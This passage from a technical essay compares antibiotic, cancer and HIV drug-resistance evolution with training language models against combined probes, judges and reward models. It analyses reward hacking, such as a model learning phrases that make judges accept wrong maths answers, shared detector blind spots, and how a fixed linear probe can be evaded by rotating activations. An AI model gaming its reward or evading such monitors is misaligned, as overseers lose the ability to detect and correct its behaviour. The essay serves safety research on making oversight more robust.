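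In the simulations at these doses, the combination drove 10% of populations to extinction, and the best-timed switch drove 63% to extinction. Switching did better than the combination only when c was above about 0.4, and both treatments did badly as cross-resistance approached full strength. The timing of the switch matters a great deal. In more than 97% of the populations that recovered, resistance to drug 2 was already present at the switch, which fits the failure of late switching in Bozic and colleagues' model. The switch might be harder to time in a real tumour, because doctors can identify the tumour's lowest point only after it has started to regrow.

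### Higher mutation rates

A drug combination can fail even when no single mutation defeats both drugs. If the mutation rate rises tenfold, the number of cells that resist one drug rises about tenfold, but the number that resist two rises about a hundredfold. Gifford, Berríos-Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Mutators can drive the evolution of multi-resistance to antibiotics*, tested the effect of a high mutation rate in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* by mixing ordinary bacteria with "mutators", whose broken DNA repair gives them about 80 times the usual mutation rate. Natural populations often contain mutators, at frequencies of up to 30%.

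Mutators made up 0%, 6%, 10% or 30% of each population at the start. Over six days, the bacteria received rifampicin, nalidixic acid, both drugs or neither. The dose of each drug doubled daily from 0.625 to 20 milligrams per litre, and ordinary bacteria stopped growing at 10. No population without mutators evolved resistance to both drugs when it received both. In the groups that contained mutators and received at least one drug, between 23.3% and 61.7% of populations evolved double resistance.

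The measured mutation rates rule out the simplest explanation, that mutators acquired both mutations in one division. Resistance to rifampicin arises about 6.7 times per billion divisions and resistance to nalidixic acid about 0.74 times, so an ordinary cell has a 5 × 10^-18 chance of acquiring both at once. A mutator acquires each mutation 80 times as often, which raises the chance 6,400-fold, but only to 3.2 × 10^-14. Even when every cell in a simulation of the experiment was a mutator, just 0.4% of runs produced such a double mutant.

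The slow rise in dose almost certainly allowed the bacteria to acquire the mutations one after the other. Cells with one mutation could still multiply during the first few days, and their descendants then had many chances to acquire the other. A simulation that allowed only one resistance mutation per division reproduced the main results. All 29 doubly resistant strains that Gifford and colleagues sequenced had separate mutations in the targets of the two drugs. Most also had changes in genes for pumps that can expel several drugs, but double resistance did not require these changes.

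Combining the drugs still suppressed double resistance better than either drug alone. In the single-drug treatments, mutators spread along with the resistance they had produced, then generated resistance to a drug the bacteria had never been exposed to. The experiment used only one pair of drugs, but it shows that independent mechanisms are not enough to prevent double resistance if the population mutates quickly and the full dose arrives late.

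### Gaps in space and time

A slowly rising dose gives bacteria time to acquire resistance in steps. Drug combinations can also allow stepwise resistance when the drugs reach different parts of the body. *Imperfect drug penetration leads to spatial monotherapy and rapid evolution* (Moreno-Gamez, Hill and colleagues, 2015) models a patient's body as compartments that contain both drugs, one drug or neither. Pathogens migrate between compartments, and either drug alone can stop their growth. Treatment fails once a doubly resistant strain takes over the compartment with both drugs, which makes up most of the body.

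Suppose both drugs reach the same tissues and miss a small refuge. Mutants that resist one drug arise in the refuge, but resistance has a fitness cost, so the ordinary strain outcompetes them there, and they can't survive where both drugs are present. Resistance to both drugs must therefore arise from two mutations in quick succession. Now suppose a small region receives only drug 1. A strain that resists drug 1 is the fittest there and can form a large, stable population, which then needs only one more mutation to spread to the rest of the body.

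With values typical of HIV treatment, the risk of failure rose steeply with the size of the region that had only one drug, even when that region was 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the region with both. Moreno-Gamez and colleagues conclude that leaving a small area without any drug can be safer than treating it with only one. In a training constraint, the counterpart might be a set of prompts or layers that only one of several probes covers.

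*Spatial heterogeneity in drug concentrations can facilitate the emergence of resistance* (2014) modeled a cancer with two compartments and found that uneven drug levels speed up resistance only when cell migration is below a threshold. Above that threshold, they slow resistance, presumably because cells keep leaving the low-drug area for places where the drug kills them.

Evidence from patients is less clear than the models. Some people with HIV develop resistance to one drug after another despite taking three at once. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* found that spatial gaps in drug coverage could reproduce this pattern, including new resistance after years of treatment. Gaps in time, caused by missed doses or by drugs that leave the body at different rates, could explain the order in which resistance appears but not why it keeps appearing after years. Both kinds of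 gap exist, but that doesn't prove either causes the resistance.

*The within-host evolution of antimicrobial resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* describes evidence that some lesions receive only one drug at an effective concentration. But when Dheda and colleagues examined patients whose treatment for multidrug-resistant tuberculosis had failed, they found only a minority of lesions like this. Higher resistance was associated with low concentrations of several drugs. Weak treatment everywhere may therefore matter as much as one drug failing to reach a few lesions.

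### Doses and interactions

Combining drugs often means giving less of each, because full doses of several may be too toxic. Nyhoegen and colleagues modelled 10^10 bacteria and kept the total dose the same whether they used one drug or two. Two drugs were almost always better. A mutation that let a cell tolerate 28 times the usual dose of one drug protected it well against that drug alone, but in the combination the cell still had to survive half a dose of the other drug.

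The exceptions involved drugs whose effect rises steeply with the dose. If the effect grows with the square of the dose, half a dose has a quarter of the effect, so half doses of two such drugs have only half the effect of a full dose of one. A combination may then fail to stop even ordinary bacteria at a total dose that would work for a single drug. In the model, adding a third or fourth drug helped when mutation rates were high, but otherwise made little difference or did harm. Developers face a similar choice if they have to divide a fixed total penalty among several probes.

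Drugs can also strengthen each other, which is called synergy, or weaken each other. Suppose that each of two drugs alone reduces a cell's growth to 70% of normal. If they act independently, together they reduce it to 49%, so a cell that becomes resistant to one of them improves from 49% to 70%. If they are synergistic, together they might reduce growth to 10%. Resistance to one drug also removes the synergy, so the cell then improves from 10% to 70%. Synergy therefore increases the advantage a cell gains from the first step towards resisting both drugs, while drugs that weaken each other reduce it. Raymond cautions that there is little good evidence of synergy in patients, apart from those with very weak immune systems, so the problem may be more common in the laboratory than in the clinic.

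### What clinical trials found

The most direct evidence comes from trials that randomly assigned patients to more or fewer antibiotics. In *The effect of combining antibiotics on resistance*, Siedentop, Kachalov and colleagues (2024) found 42 such trials and could pool 29 of them, with 5,054 patients. They counted resistance as acquired if a patient had a resistant bacterium at follow-up that was not there at the start.

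The pooled odds ratio was 1.23 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.25), where a value below 1 would favour more antibiotics. The data are therefore compatible with considerable benefit or harm. Results varied widely between trials. More antibiotics reduced resistance in infections with *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium (odds ratio 0.14), and with the *Mycobacterium avium* complex, which is related to tuberculosis (0.18). They increased it in infections with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (3.42), although Raymond cites work in which combinations preserved rifampicin's effect on the same species.

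Few of these trials were a good test of drug combinations, which may explain why they appear to give poor support to a method with such a good record against tuberculosis and HIV. Only nine of the 42 explicitly defined a resistance outcome, and most had too few patients to detect even a large difference. The pooled analysis contained no tuberculosis trials. Two met the criteria, but nobody in either acquired resistance, so they could not contribute to the pooled odds ratio.

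Many trials also compared different drugs instead of adding one drug to another. If one group takes drug A and the other takes B and C, the result depends partly on how good each drug is and how common resistance to it already was. When the groups shared no drugs, the odds ratio for resistance with more drugs was 4.73. When Siedentop and colleagues counted only resistance to drugs that both groups had received, it was 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.81. That comparison is closest to the multiplication argument, because it tests whether adding a drug protects the one already in use. However, it is one of many subgroup results, and the results varied considerably between trials.

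In an older review that Raymond cites, resistance also emerged less often in infections treated with combinations (3.1%) than in those treated with single drugs (5.6%). But Siedentop and colleagues describe the underlying studies as observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the gap.

Combinations may also work less well for biological reasons. Many common bacteria exchange plasmids, small pieces of DNA that can carry several resistance genes. A cell that picks one up may become resistant to both drugs in a single step, much as it would through a cross-resistance mutation. Woods and Read add that in ordinary infections, the main threat often comes from bacteria elsewhere in the body that are harmless now but may later cause disease. An extra antibiotic exposes these bacteria to selection too, and doctors usually don't know which species are present or what they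 already resist.

### When the multiplication holds

Taken together, the models, experiments and trials suggest that the chances of resisting each drug multiply, and that the result protects the patient, under these conditions:

- No single mutation, pump or plasmid defeats all the drugs. Partial cross-resistance may be tolerable if cells that have it still die faster than they divide.
- Resistance to each drug is rare before treatment begins. Raymond notes that earlier treatment with single drugs is a major risk factor for the failure of tuberculosis combinations.
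- The population is small enough, and mutates slowly enough, that it is unlikely to contain a cell resistant to every drug.
- The drugs reach the same places at effective doses, start working at about the same time and remain active for about as long as each other.
- Cells that resist one drug cannot multiply under the others. Otherwise they can acquire the remaining mutations one at a time.
- The drugs don't depend on strong synergy, which a single resistance mutation could remove.

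## Do several constraints multiply the difficulty of escape?

One of these conditions is that cells resistant to one drug must not multiply under the others, and training easily violates it. If evading one of three detectors reduces a model's penalty, training can reinforce that evasion and then add the next. The difficulty of escaping several constraints therefore depends on how the developer combines the detectors' scores, and also on whether the detectors share blind spots.

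### Two worked examples

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model samples answers during training and the reward penalises any violation caught by at least one detector. If each detector independently misses 10% of violations, one violation in 10 passes a single detector and one in 1,000 passes three. If the model samples 100 violations during training, the chance that at least one passes all three detectors is about 10%.

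Now suppose that 1% of violations lie in a shared blind spot, where no detector catches anything, and that each detector still independently misses 10% of the rest. The share that passes three detectors is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.011

or about one in 90, and the chance that 100 violations include an escape rises to 67%. More detectors shrink only the second term, so even a hundred of them can't push the share below one in 100. Cross-resistance had the same effect in the tumour calculations.

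Gradient descent on a sum of penalties works differently. Suppose that evading a probe means moving the activations some distance in one direction, that k probes have k directions at right angles to each other, and that the behaviour survives all of these moves. If dᵢ is the distance still to go for probe i, let the penalty be

(λ/2) · (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²)

Each term has curvature λ. With small steps, gradient descent shrinks each distance dᵢ at the rate λdᵢ, so a fraction e^(−λt) of every distance remains after time t, the number of steps times the learning rate. The model has covered 90% of the distance in every direction when e^(−λt) = 0.1, or t = ln(10)/λ ≈ 2.3/λ. This time doesn't depend on the number of probes, because each update moves the model in all k directions at once. The penalty from a real probe flattens as its score approaches zero, which would change the times, but the moves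 would still happen in parallel.

### How the combining rule decides

The two results differ because a sum of penalties rewards each evasion separately, while the sampling example gives no partial credit. In the sampling example, an answer that evades two detectors but not the third gets the same penalty as one that all three catch, so the model has to evade all three in a single answer to lower the penalty.

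The difficulties in the sampling example would also add instead of multiplying if the model could learn to evade the three detectors one at a time. The model needs about 10 violations to find one that evades a given detector. If training then makes that evasion routine, it needs about 10 more for each of the other two detectors, or about 30 in total instead of 1,000. The bacteria that acquired resistance to two drugs during a slow rise in dose also did so one drug at a time.

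Averaging the scores also gives partial credit, but each probe then has only 1/k of the weight. In the gradient example, the time to escape becomes 2.3k/λ. Ten probes last ten times as long as one, so the delay grows linearly with the number of probes rather than multiplying with each one added. The developer could get the same delay by cutting the weight of a single probe to a tenth. Either approach also weakens the pressure to give up the behaviour.

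Taking the maximum score means penalising each answer according to whichever detector is most confident. If the detectors only output yes or no, the penalty disappears only when the answer evades all of them, so the difficulties multiply. If they output continuous scores, any reduction in the highest score lowers the penalty. Gradient descent then lowers one probe's score until another's is highest, so it works through the probes in turn and the total time is again about 2.3k/λ.

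A threshold rule applies a fixed penalty whenever any detector's score exceeds a limit. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it can't serve as a penalty in the loss, but it works as a penalty in the reward, where it preserves the multiplied difficulty of escaping several constraints. However, the reward doesn't increase when a model becomes less abusive without getting below the limit, and the penalty provides no training signal if the detectors catch every sampled answer.

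### One probe against ten

Wehner and Fritz compared one probe with ten in their toxicity experiment, both with the penalty in the loss and with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The starting model wrote five answers to each of 10,000 toxic comments. For each comment, the answer with the lowest probe score became the preferred one and the answer with the highest score became the rejected one. No gradient flows through the probe, so DPO here resembles a penalty in the reward.

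With ten probes, the preference runs averaged the probes' scores, while the loss-penalty runs cycled through the probes one at a time. For comparison, another preference run chose the pairs with the text classifier, and another run on the toxic comments had no penalty. The starting model gave toxic answers to 22% or 23% of the test comments.

| Training | Toxic answers | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, refitted probes |
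|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Loss penalty, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Loss penalty, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Preference training reduced toxicity and left it easy to detect in the answers that were still toxic. The loss penalty barely reduced toxicity. The difference between 38% and 35% is three answers out of 100, and a separate set of runs gave 40% without a penalty and 37% with the same ten-probe settings, so repeating the experiment changed the results almost as much as the probes did. In that set, Wehner and Fritz also raised the weight of the penalty a thousandfold and tried three ways of combining ten probes, but toxicity stayed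 between 32% and 42%. Cycling through the probes gave the lowest average, 35%, compared with 39% for averaging their scores or picking a probe at random for each batch.

The models trained with the loss penalty continued to write toxic answers, but they did not escape detection, since every kind of probe still separated those answers from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.94. The penalty was too weak. Because training against one probe never defeated it, the experiment can't show whether ten would have lasted longer.

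Wehner and Fritz conclude in their abstract that using diverse probes has "minimal practical benefit", because refitting a probe recovers its accuracy. That fits the loss-penalty runs, where the AUC was 0.942 for the single training probe and 0.973 for refitted ones, but it fits the preference runs less well. There, going from one probe to ten raised the held-out AUC from 0.938 to 0.994, which they describe as a 90% reduction in error. Refitting after single-probe training reached only 0.926, so on these numbers, using ten probes preserved accuracy that refitting did not recover.

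Each result comes from a single training seed, though, and Wehner and Fritz warn that the results are noisy. The AUC may have been measured on the 100 test answers, only 14 of which were toxic after single-probe training. If so, its standard error would be about 0.05, nearly as large as the whole improvement.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training protects detectability because the model needs the features the probe reads in order to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. A simpler possible explanation is that the probes scored the answers before training began, so the model could never be rewarded for a new evasion. This wouldn't explain why detectability fell most after training with the text classifier, which also scored the answers in advance.

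The ten probes' weight vectors pointed in different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Wehner and Fritz take this as a sign that the probes are less likely to fail together. But all ten learned from labels assigned by the same text classifier, so they could all miss whatever abuse it misses. In the gradient example, if ten probes with this similarity take turns and each score has to fall by the same amount, escape takes only about three times as long as with one probe, instead of the ten times it would take if the probes were at right angles.

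### Ensembles of reward models

The idea of combining detectors appeared earlier in work on reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. A language model trained to maximise a reward model's score often exploits errors in that score, so the predicted reward rises while the real quality of the answers falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking, and it is the text-based counterpart of escape.

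Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested groups of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They used a much larger model in place of human judgement, so they could measure true quality directly. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and taking the mean minus an amount that grew with disagreement among the models. The lowest reward corresponds to the highest penalty, so the second rule is equivalent to the maximum rule.

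When the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers and the ensemble chose the best, the lowest-score and disagreement rules prevented overoptimisation entirely. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when 25% of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the first two rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

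Those results look encouraging, but seeds are a weak source of variety. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward models share fewer errors if their pretraining differs. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each, for a total of 25 per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed more on which of many answers was best. At the largest model size, two reward models ranked the same summary first out of 64 in 43% of cases if they shared the same pretraining, and in 26% if they didn't.

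Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had different pretraining. In one test, an ensemble or a single reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared that choice with the starting model's summary. The larger model scored the choice higher 90.0% of the time when the ensemble's members had different pretraining, 87.3% when only their later training differed, and 85.3% when a single reward model chose. Reward hacking under reinforcement learning was also least common with different pretraining.

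The ensemble was still exploited because its members shared the errors that mattered most. The fraction of an assistant's answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, both for the ensemble and for three of its members. Models trained to write high-quality summaries doubled their length, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models give similar scores to answers far from their training data, and optimisation moves the language model towards such answers. Different pretraining therefore reduced the members' shared errors but did not eliminate them on answers far from the training data.

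The two studies disagree about the combining rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually did as well as any other rule, and that taking the lowest score was generally worse. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared six rules with five judges choosing among 32 answers to maths problems, and none was clearly better than the mean at finding correct answers. Five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points on average. All of these rules use continuous scores and give at least some partial credit, so none of the comparisons tests the all-or-nothing case, in which the difficulty should multiply.

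### Training against several judges

More recent experiments have used language models as judges, often from different companies. These judges read text instead of activations, but training against them shows what happens when quite different detectors are used together.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, rewarded a small model for maths solutions that a judge model rated correct. When the model was its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed during longer training while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". They then averaged the scores of four judges, the model itself and three unrelated ones. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way, because the model learned phrases that most of the judges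 accepted. An average gives partial credit, so the difficulty might still multiply under a stricter rule, but the result shows that judges from four model families can share a weakness that training exploits.

A stricter rule doesn't help if the judges share enough errors. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), language models learned by reinforcement learning to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The judges wrongly rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire, so their error was a false alarm rather than a missed violation. A yes-or-no majority vote of five judges still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about such capitals. The two models trained on its verdicts refused to name 85% and 95% of these capitals they had known.

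Those twelve answers covered 1.6% of the set's 750 questions. In another run, Yue and Vance changed by hand only the verdicts on those twelve, and refusals of former capitals on new questions rose from 5% to 90%. The model had generalized an error on a small share of the training examples to a whole category. If missed violations generalize in the same way, a few examples could be enough for a model to learn the kind of violation that all its detectors miss.

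*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes which errors remain as more reward models are averaged. Averaging n reward models shrinks their independent errors in proportion to 1/√n, but the trained model converges to one that follows the error they share. The damage also grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. The analysis starts from the known result that the best possible training under a KL penalty of weight κ multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/κ), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

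In the sampling example, this result means that violations in a small shared blind spot make up a much larger share of all violations after training. Suppose a caught violation loses 1 point of reward and κ is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds that a violation passes every detector by e⁵, or about 148. With three independent detectors, about 13% of the violations the trained model still produces would pass them all. If the detectors share the 1% blind spot, about 62% would pass, and using ten detectors would reduce that only to 60%.

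### How often different detectors fail together

For two detectors with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The multiplication argument keeps only the first term. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured both terms for probes that judge whether a claim is true. They used 15 open-weight models and five datasets, and compared the probes with the models' own written verdicts. Two probes on different models both accepted 9.1% of false claims, while two written verdicts both accepted 13.3%. The probes did better only because each was more accurate. Their errors were about as correlated as those of the written verdicts, at 0.28 against 0.25.

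If two detectors each miss 10% of violations and their errors have a correlation of 0.28, about 3.5% of violations would get past both, compared with 1% if the errors were independent. Gorbett and colleagues paired probes on different models. Several probes on one model read the same activations, so their errors are probably at least as correlated.

Choosing models from different families helped only modestly. For logistic probes, the kind Wehner and Fritz used, it reduced the correlation from 0.42 to 0.35, but the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For a simpler probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 and shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9%. The gain from variety is small enough that differences in accuracy can cancel it. There may also be less variety to choose from as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models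 agree more often when both are wrong.

For larger groups, a convenient summary is the effective number of independent detectors,

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

where ρ is now the average correlation over all pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine language models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. No number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

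### Measuring a shared blind spot

Correlations between pairs of detectors don't determine how often all of them miss together. Suppose someone tosses two coins. Detector A misses when the first coin lands heads, B when the second does, and C when the two coins match. Each detector misses half the time, and any two miss together a quarter of the time, as independent detectors would. Three independent detectors would all miss together one time in eight, but these three do so a quarter of the time. If C instead misses when the coins differ, the individual and pairwise rates stay the same, but the three never miss together.

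Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved this limitation in general and found that it matters in practice. In one test, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate is wide (3.0% to 8.1%) but excludes 2.3%.

A developer should therefore measure how often all the detectors miss the same violation, using a set of independently confirmed violations. If each of 300 violations is caught by at least one detector, the rate at which all of them miss is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 violations.

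The detectors' scores can't replace these labels. Afrin and Shihab proved that judges' scores can't reveal an error common to all of them, since a bad answer that every judge overrates produces the same numbers as a good answer that every judge rates correctly. Disagreement among detectors reveals only the errors they don't share. Some outside source of truth is necessary, and a small amount may help a lot. When Rentschler and Roberts gave a single judge the correct answers to 1% of the training problems, extended training no longer caused a collapse, though accuracy fell slightly.

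Logic can reveal some of the errors that detectors share without using labels, which may be missing for deception. Gorbett and colleagues gave each detector pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and its reverse. If two detectors both accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. Counting these cases gives a lower bound on shared error, but sometimes a very low one. For probes, it revealed between 5% and 77% of the false claims that both accepted, depending on the kind of probe and the dataset. It missed the rest because the detectors accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers were consistent.

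Measurements made before training can also mislead, because training changes the model's answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less and less about a language model's answers as its training went on, particularly when the reward models had been pretrained differently. The reward hacks that all the reward models favoured emerged during the same training. A more relevant test would be to train against one detector until the model escapes it, confirm that the behaviour is still there, and then run a second detector that was not used in training. If the second detector misses 10% of those escapes, as it does with ordinary violations, its errors on them are independent of the first detector's. If it misses most of them, adding it to the training would have helped very little.

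## Does the distance to the nearest escape predict how long a constraint lasts?

A developer who can't find detectors with independent errors could instead look for a constraint whose nearest escape is far from the starting model. Training should then take longer to reach that escape. Doctors use the same idea when they choose HIV drugs, where the distance is the number of single-letter genetic changes the virus needs to become resistant.

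### Counting mutations in HIV

*Optimal Antiviral Switching to Minimize Resistance Risk in HIV Therapy* gives the example of a patient who takes abacavir, lamivudine and nevirapine. Three mutations in one viral enzyme make the virus resistant to all three drugs, so the resistant strain is at a distance of 3 mutations from ordinary virus. When this strain takes over, the patient switches to tenofovir, zidovudine and nelfinavir. Resistance to these drugs is 4 mutations away from ordinary virus but 6 away from the resistant strain. Two of that strain's mutations make it more sensitive to tenofovir and zidovudine, so it would have to reverse them.

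Distance therefore depends on where the population starts, and earlier failures can shorten it. If doctors later combine abacavir, zidovudine and nevirapine, the nearest resistant strain is 5 mutations from ordinary virus but only 2 or 3 from the strain that became resistant to the second treatment. Likewise, a model that has escaped one probe may be closer to or further from escaping the next one than it was at the start.

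The study also estimates the risk that a resistant virus already exists when a treatment begins. With N viruses in the body, a mutation rate μ per letter and a distance d, the risk is about

1 − e^(−N·μ^d)

At distance 2, the chance that a resistant virus exists in advance is 64% for a patient with 30,000 copies of the virus per millilitre of blood and 7% for one with 2,000. At distance 3 or more, it is very low. Requiring one more mutation greatly reduces the risk because it multiplies the expected number of resistant viruses, N·μ^d, by μ, which for HIV is a few chances in 100,000.

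However, the number of mutations needed for full resistance can overstate how hard it is to evolve. A strain with only some of them may be resistant enough to survive the treatment and then acquire the rest. Whether that happens depends on what each mutation does without the others.

### The order of the mutations

In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (2006), Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues studied five mutations in a bacterial enzyme that breaks down penicillin and related antibiotics. They built all 32 combinations and measured the lowest concentration of the antibiotic cefotaxime that stopped bacteria with each combination from growing. This was 0.088 micrograms per millilitre without the mutations and about 4,100 with all five.

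Five mutations can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Only 18 of these orders raised resistance at every step. Each of the other 102 includes at least one mutation that is useless or harmful when it occurs, so natural selection is very unlikely to follow that order.

One pair of mutations shows why. G238S helps the enzyme break down cefotaxime but makes it less stable. M182T stabilises the enzyme but slightly slows it. On its own, M182T had no significant effect on resistance, but in bacteria that already had G238S, it raised the dose needed to stop their growth from 1.4 to 32. Biologists call it sign epistasis when the other mutations present determine whether a mutation helps or harms.

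None of this stopped resistance from evolving, because every combination except the best had at least one mutation available that raised resistance. But populations would tend to take the same few routes. In Weinreich and colleagues' simplest model, four of the 120 orders accounted for half of all outcomes.

Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, so it doesn't have to make changes in a particular order, but it has a similar limitation. If change B lowers the loss only after change A has happened, the gradient doesn't move the weights toward B until A is under way.

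### Landscapes with many peaks

Biologists often picture such data as a landscape where each genetic sequence is a location whose height is how well the organism grows. A peak is a sequence that no single mutation can improve, and a path is accessible if every mutation along it improves growth. On a landscape with many low peaks, most populations should get stuck before they reach a high one.

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) tested this with more than 260,000 versions of an *E. coli* gene, which differed at nine letters. They grew the bacteria in the antibiotic trimethoprim and found 514 fitness peaks. Most had lower fitness than the ordinary strain, and only 74 were high. Even so, 76.5% of simulated populations that started from random locations reached a high peak.

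A distant peak takes more mutations to reach, but it can also have far more accessible paths leading to it. Papkou and colleagues looked at the shortest paths from each sequence to the high peaks it could reach. At a distance of two mutations, 86% of these paths were accessible, compared with 21% at five and 1% at nine. But the number of orders in which the mutations can occur grows much faster than the accessible share falls. At five mutations, 21% of 120 orders is about 25, while at nine, 1% of 362,880 is about 3,600.

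A population might also go around a valley, but detours contributed little in this landscape. The shortest accessible path to a peak averaged 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 if every direct path had been open. Detours mattered more in the landscape of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies, which Wu, Dai and colleagues measured in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (2016). They varied four of the protein's amino acids, which gives 160,000 versions. When they considered only two options at each position, between 1 and 12 of the 24 direct paths to the best version were accessible.

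Wu and colleagues then sampled about 20,000 pairs of mutations that improved the protein together but made it worse separately. In more than 40% of these cases, evolution could get around the obstacle by temporarily using a third amino acid at one of the two positions. In under 20%, it could do so by temporarily changing another position. The experiment included only two other positions. Whole proteins have more, so the second kind of detour may be more common in them. A neural network has millions or billions of weights, which should leave even more room for such detours.

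How easily evolution finds high peaks varies a lot between landscapes. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, simulated evolution on six landscapes, including those of Papkou and Wu. The chance of reaching one of the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. In simulated landscapes, this chance fell as the number of peaks rose, but real landscapes don't always follow that pattern. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* describes a mutation that made an antibody's landscape more rugged but its highest peak more accessible. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, only a minority of simulated populations reached high peaks, but almost three times as many did so as when the same heights were randomly shuffled across the landscape.

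Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, considered building a trap of this kind into models whose weights anyone can download and retrain, so that training would get stuck before it reached an escape. They rejected the idea because points where training gets stuck at a high loss are rare in large networks and very hard to find, and a training method that deliberately adds random noise to its updates can escape them.

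### Distance and barriers between networks

The most obvious counterpart to a mutation count is the distance between two sets of weights. If θ₀ is the constrained model and θ₁ is a model that has escaped, this is

D = ‖θ₀ − θ₁‖ = √( Σ (θ₀ᵢ − θ₁ᵢ)² )

where the sum runs over all the weights. If no update moves the weights by more than s, training needs at least D/s updates to reach θ₁. Doubling the distance therefore doubles this minimum. That is much weaker protection than in HIV, where each extra mutation makes an existing resistant virus tens of thousands of times rarer.

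Distance says nothing about what lies between the two models. To find out, researchers mix their weights in different proportions and measure the loss of each mixture:

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁, with α running from 0 to 1

The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss of a mixture exceeds the average of the two models' losses, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture. If the barrier is near zero, the models are linearly connected, and training could in principle move in a straight line from one to the other without getting worse on the way.

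Both measures have a weakness, because many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. This may also put a linear probe close to failure.

### Why a fixed probe may be easy to evade

Suppose that one layer turns its input x into activations h = W₁x and the next layer computes W₂h. Take any matrix A that has an inverse, and replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The output is now

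W₂A⁻¹ · AW₁x = W₂W₁x

which is the same as before, but the activations have changed from h to Ah. A fixed probe still multiplies them by its old weights w. If A rotates the activations so that the concept no longer lies along w, the probe stops detecting it, although the model computes exactly what it did before. A refitted probe would find the concept in its new direction.

The rotation can also happen gradually. Suppose the concept starts along w and turns towards a direction at right angles to it. After a turn of φ degrees, its contribution to the probe's score is cos φ times the original, and the output is unchanged. If the loss penalizes the probe's score, the total loss can fall all the way along this path, which makes the path accessible in the language of landscapes.

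The activations may not have to move far, either. Lowering a probe's output from 0.9 to 0.1 requires w·h + b to fall by about 4.4, and the shortest move that achieves this has length 4.4/‖w‖. For example, in a layer with 1,000 activations of typical size 1, h has a length of about 32. If ‖w‖ is 1, a move of about 14% of that length is enough.

Real language models are less flexible than two linear layers. Many later layers use the same activations, and all of them would have to adjust if those activations changed. The penalty's gradient changes only the layers before the probe, so the later layers have to adjust through the language-modelling loss, which may rise in the meantime. In the toxicity experiment, the probe that supplied the penalty still worked well at the end of training. Training may not follow a short path to escape even if one exists, particularly if the penalty is weak.

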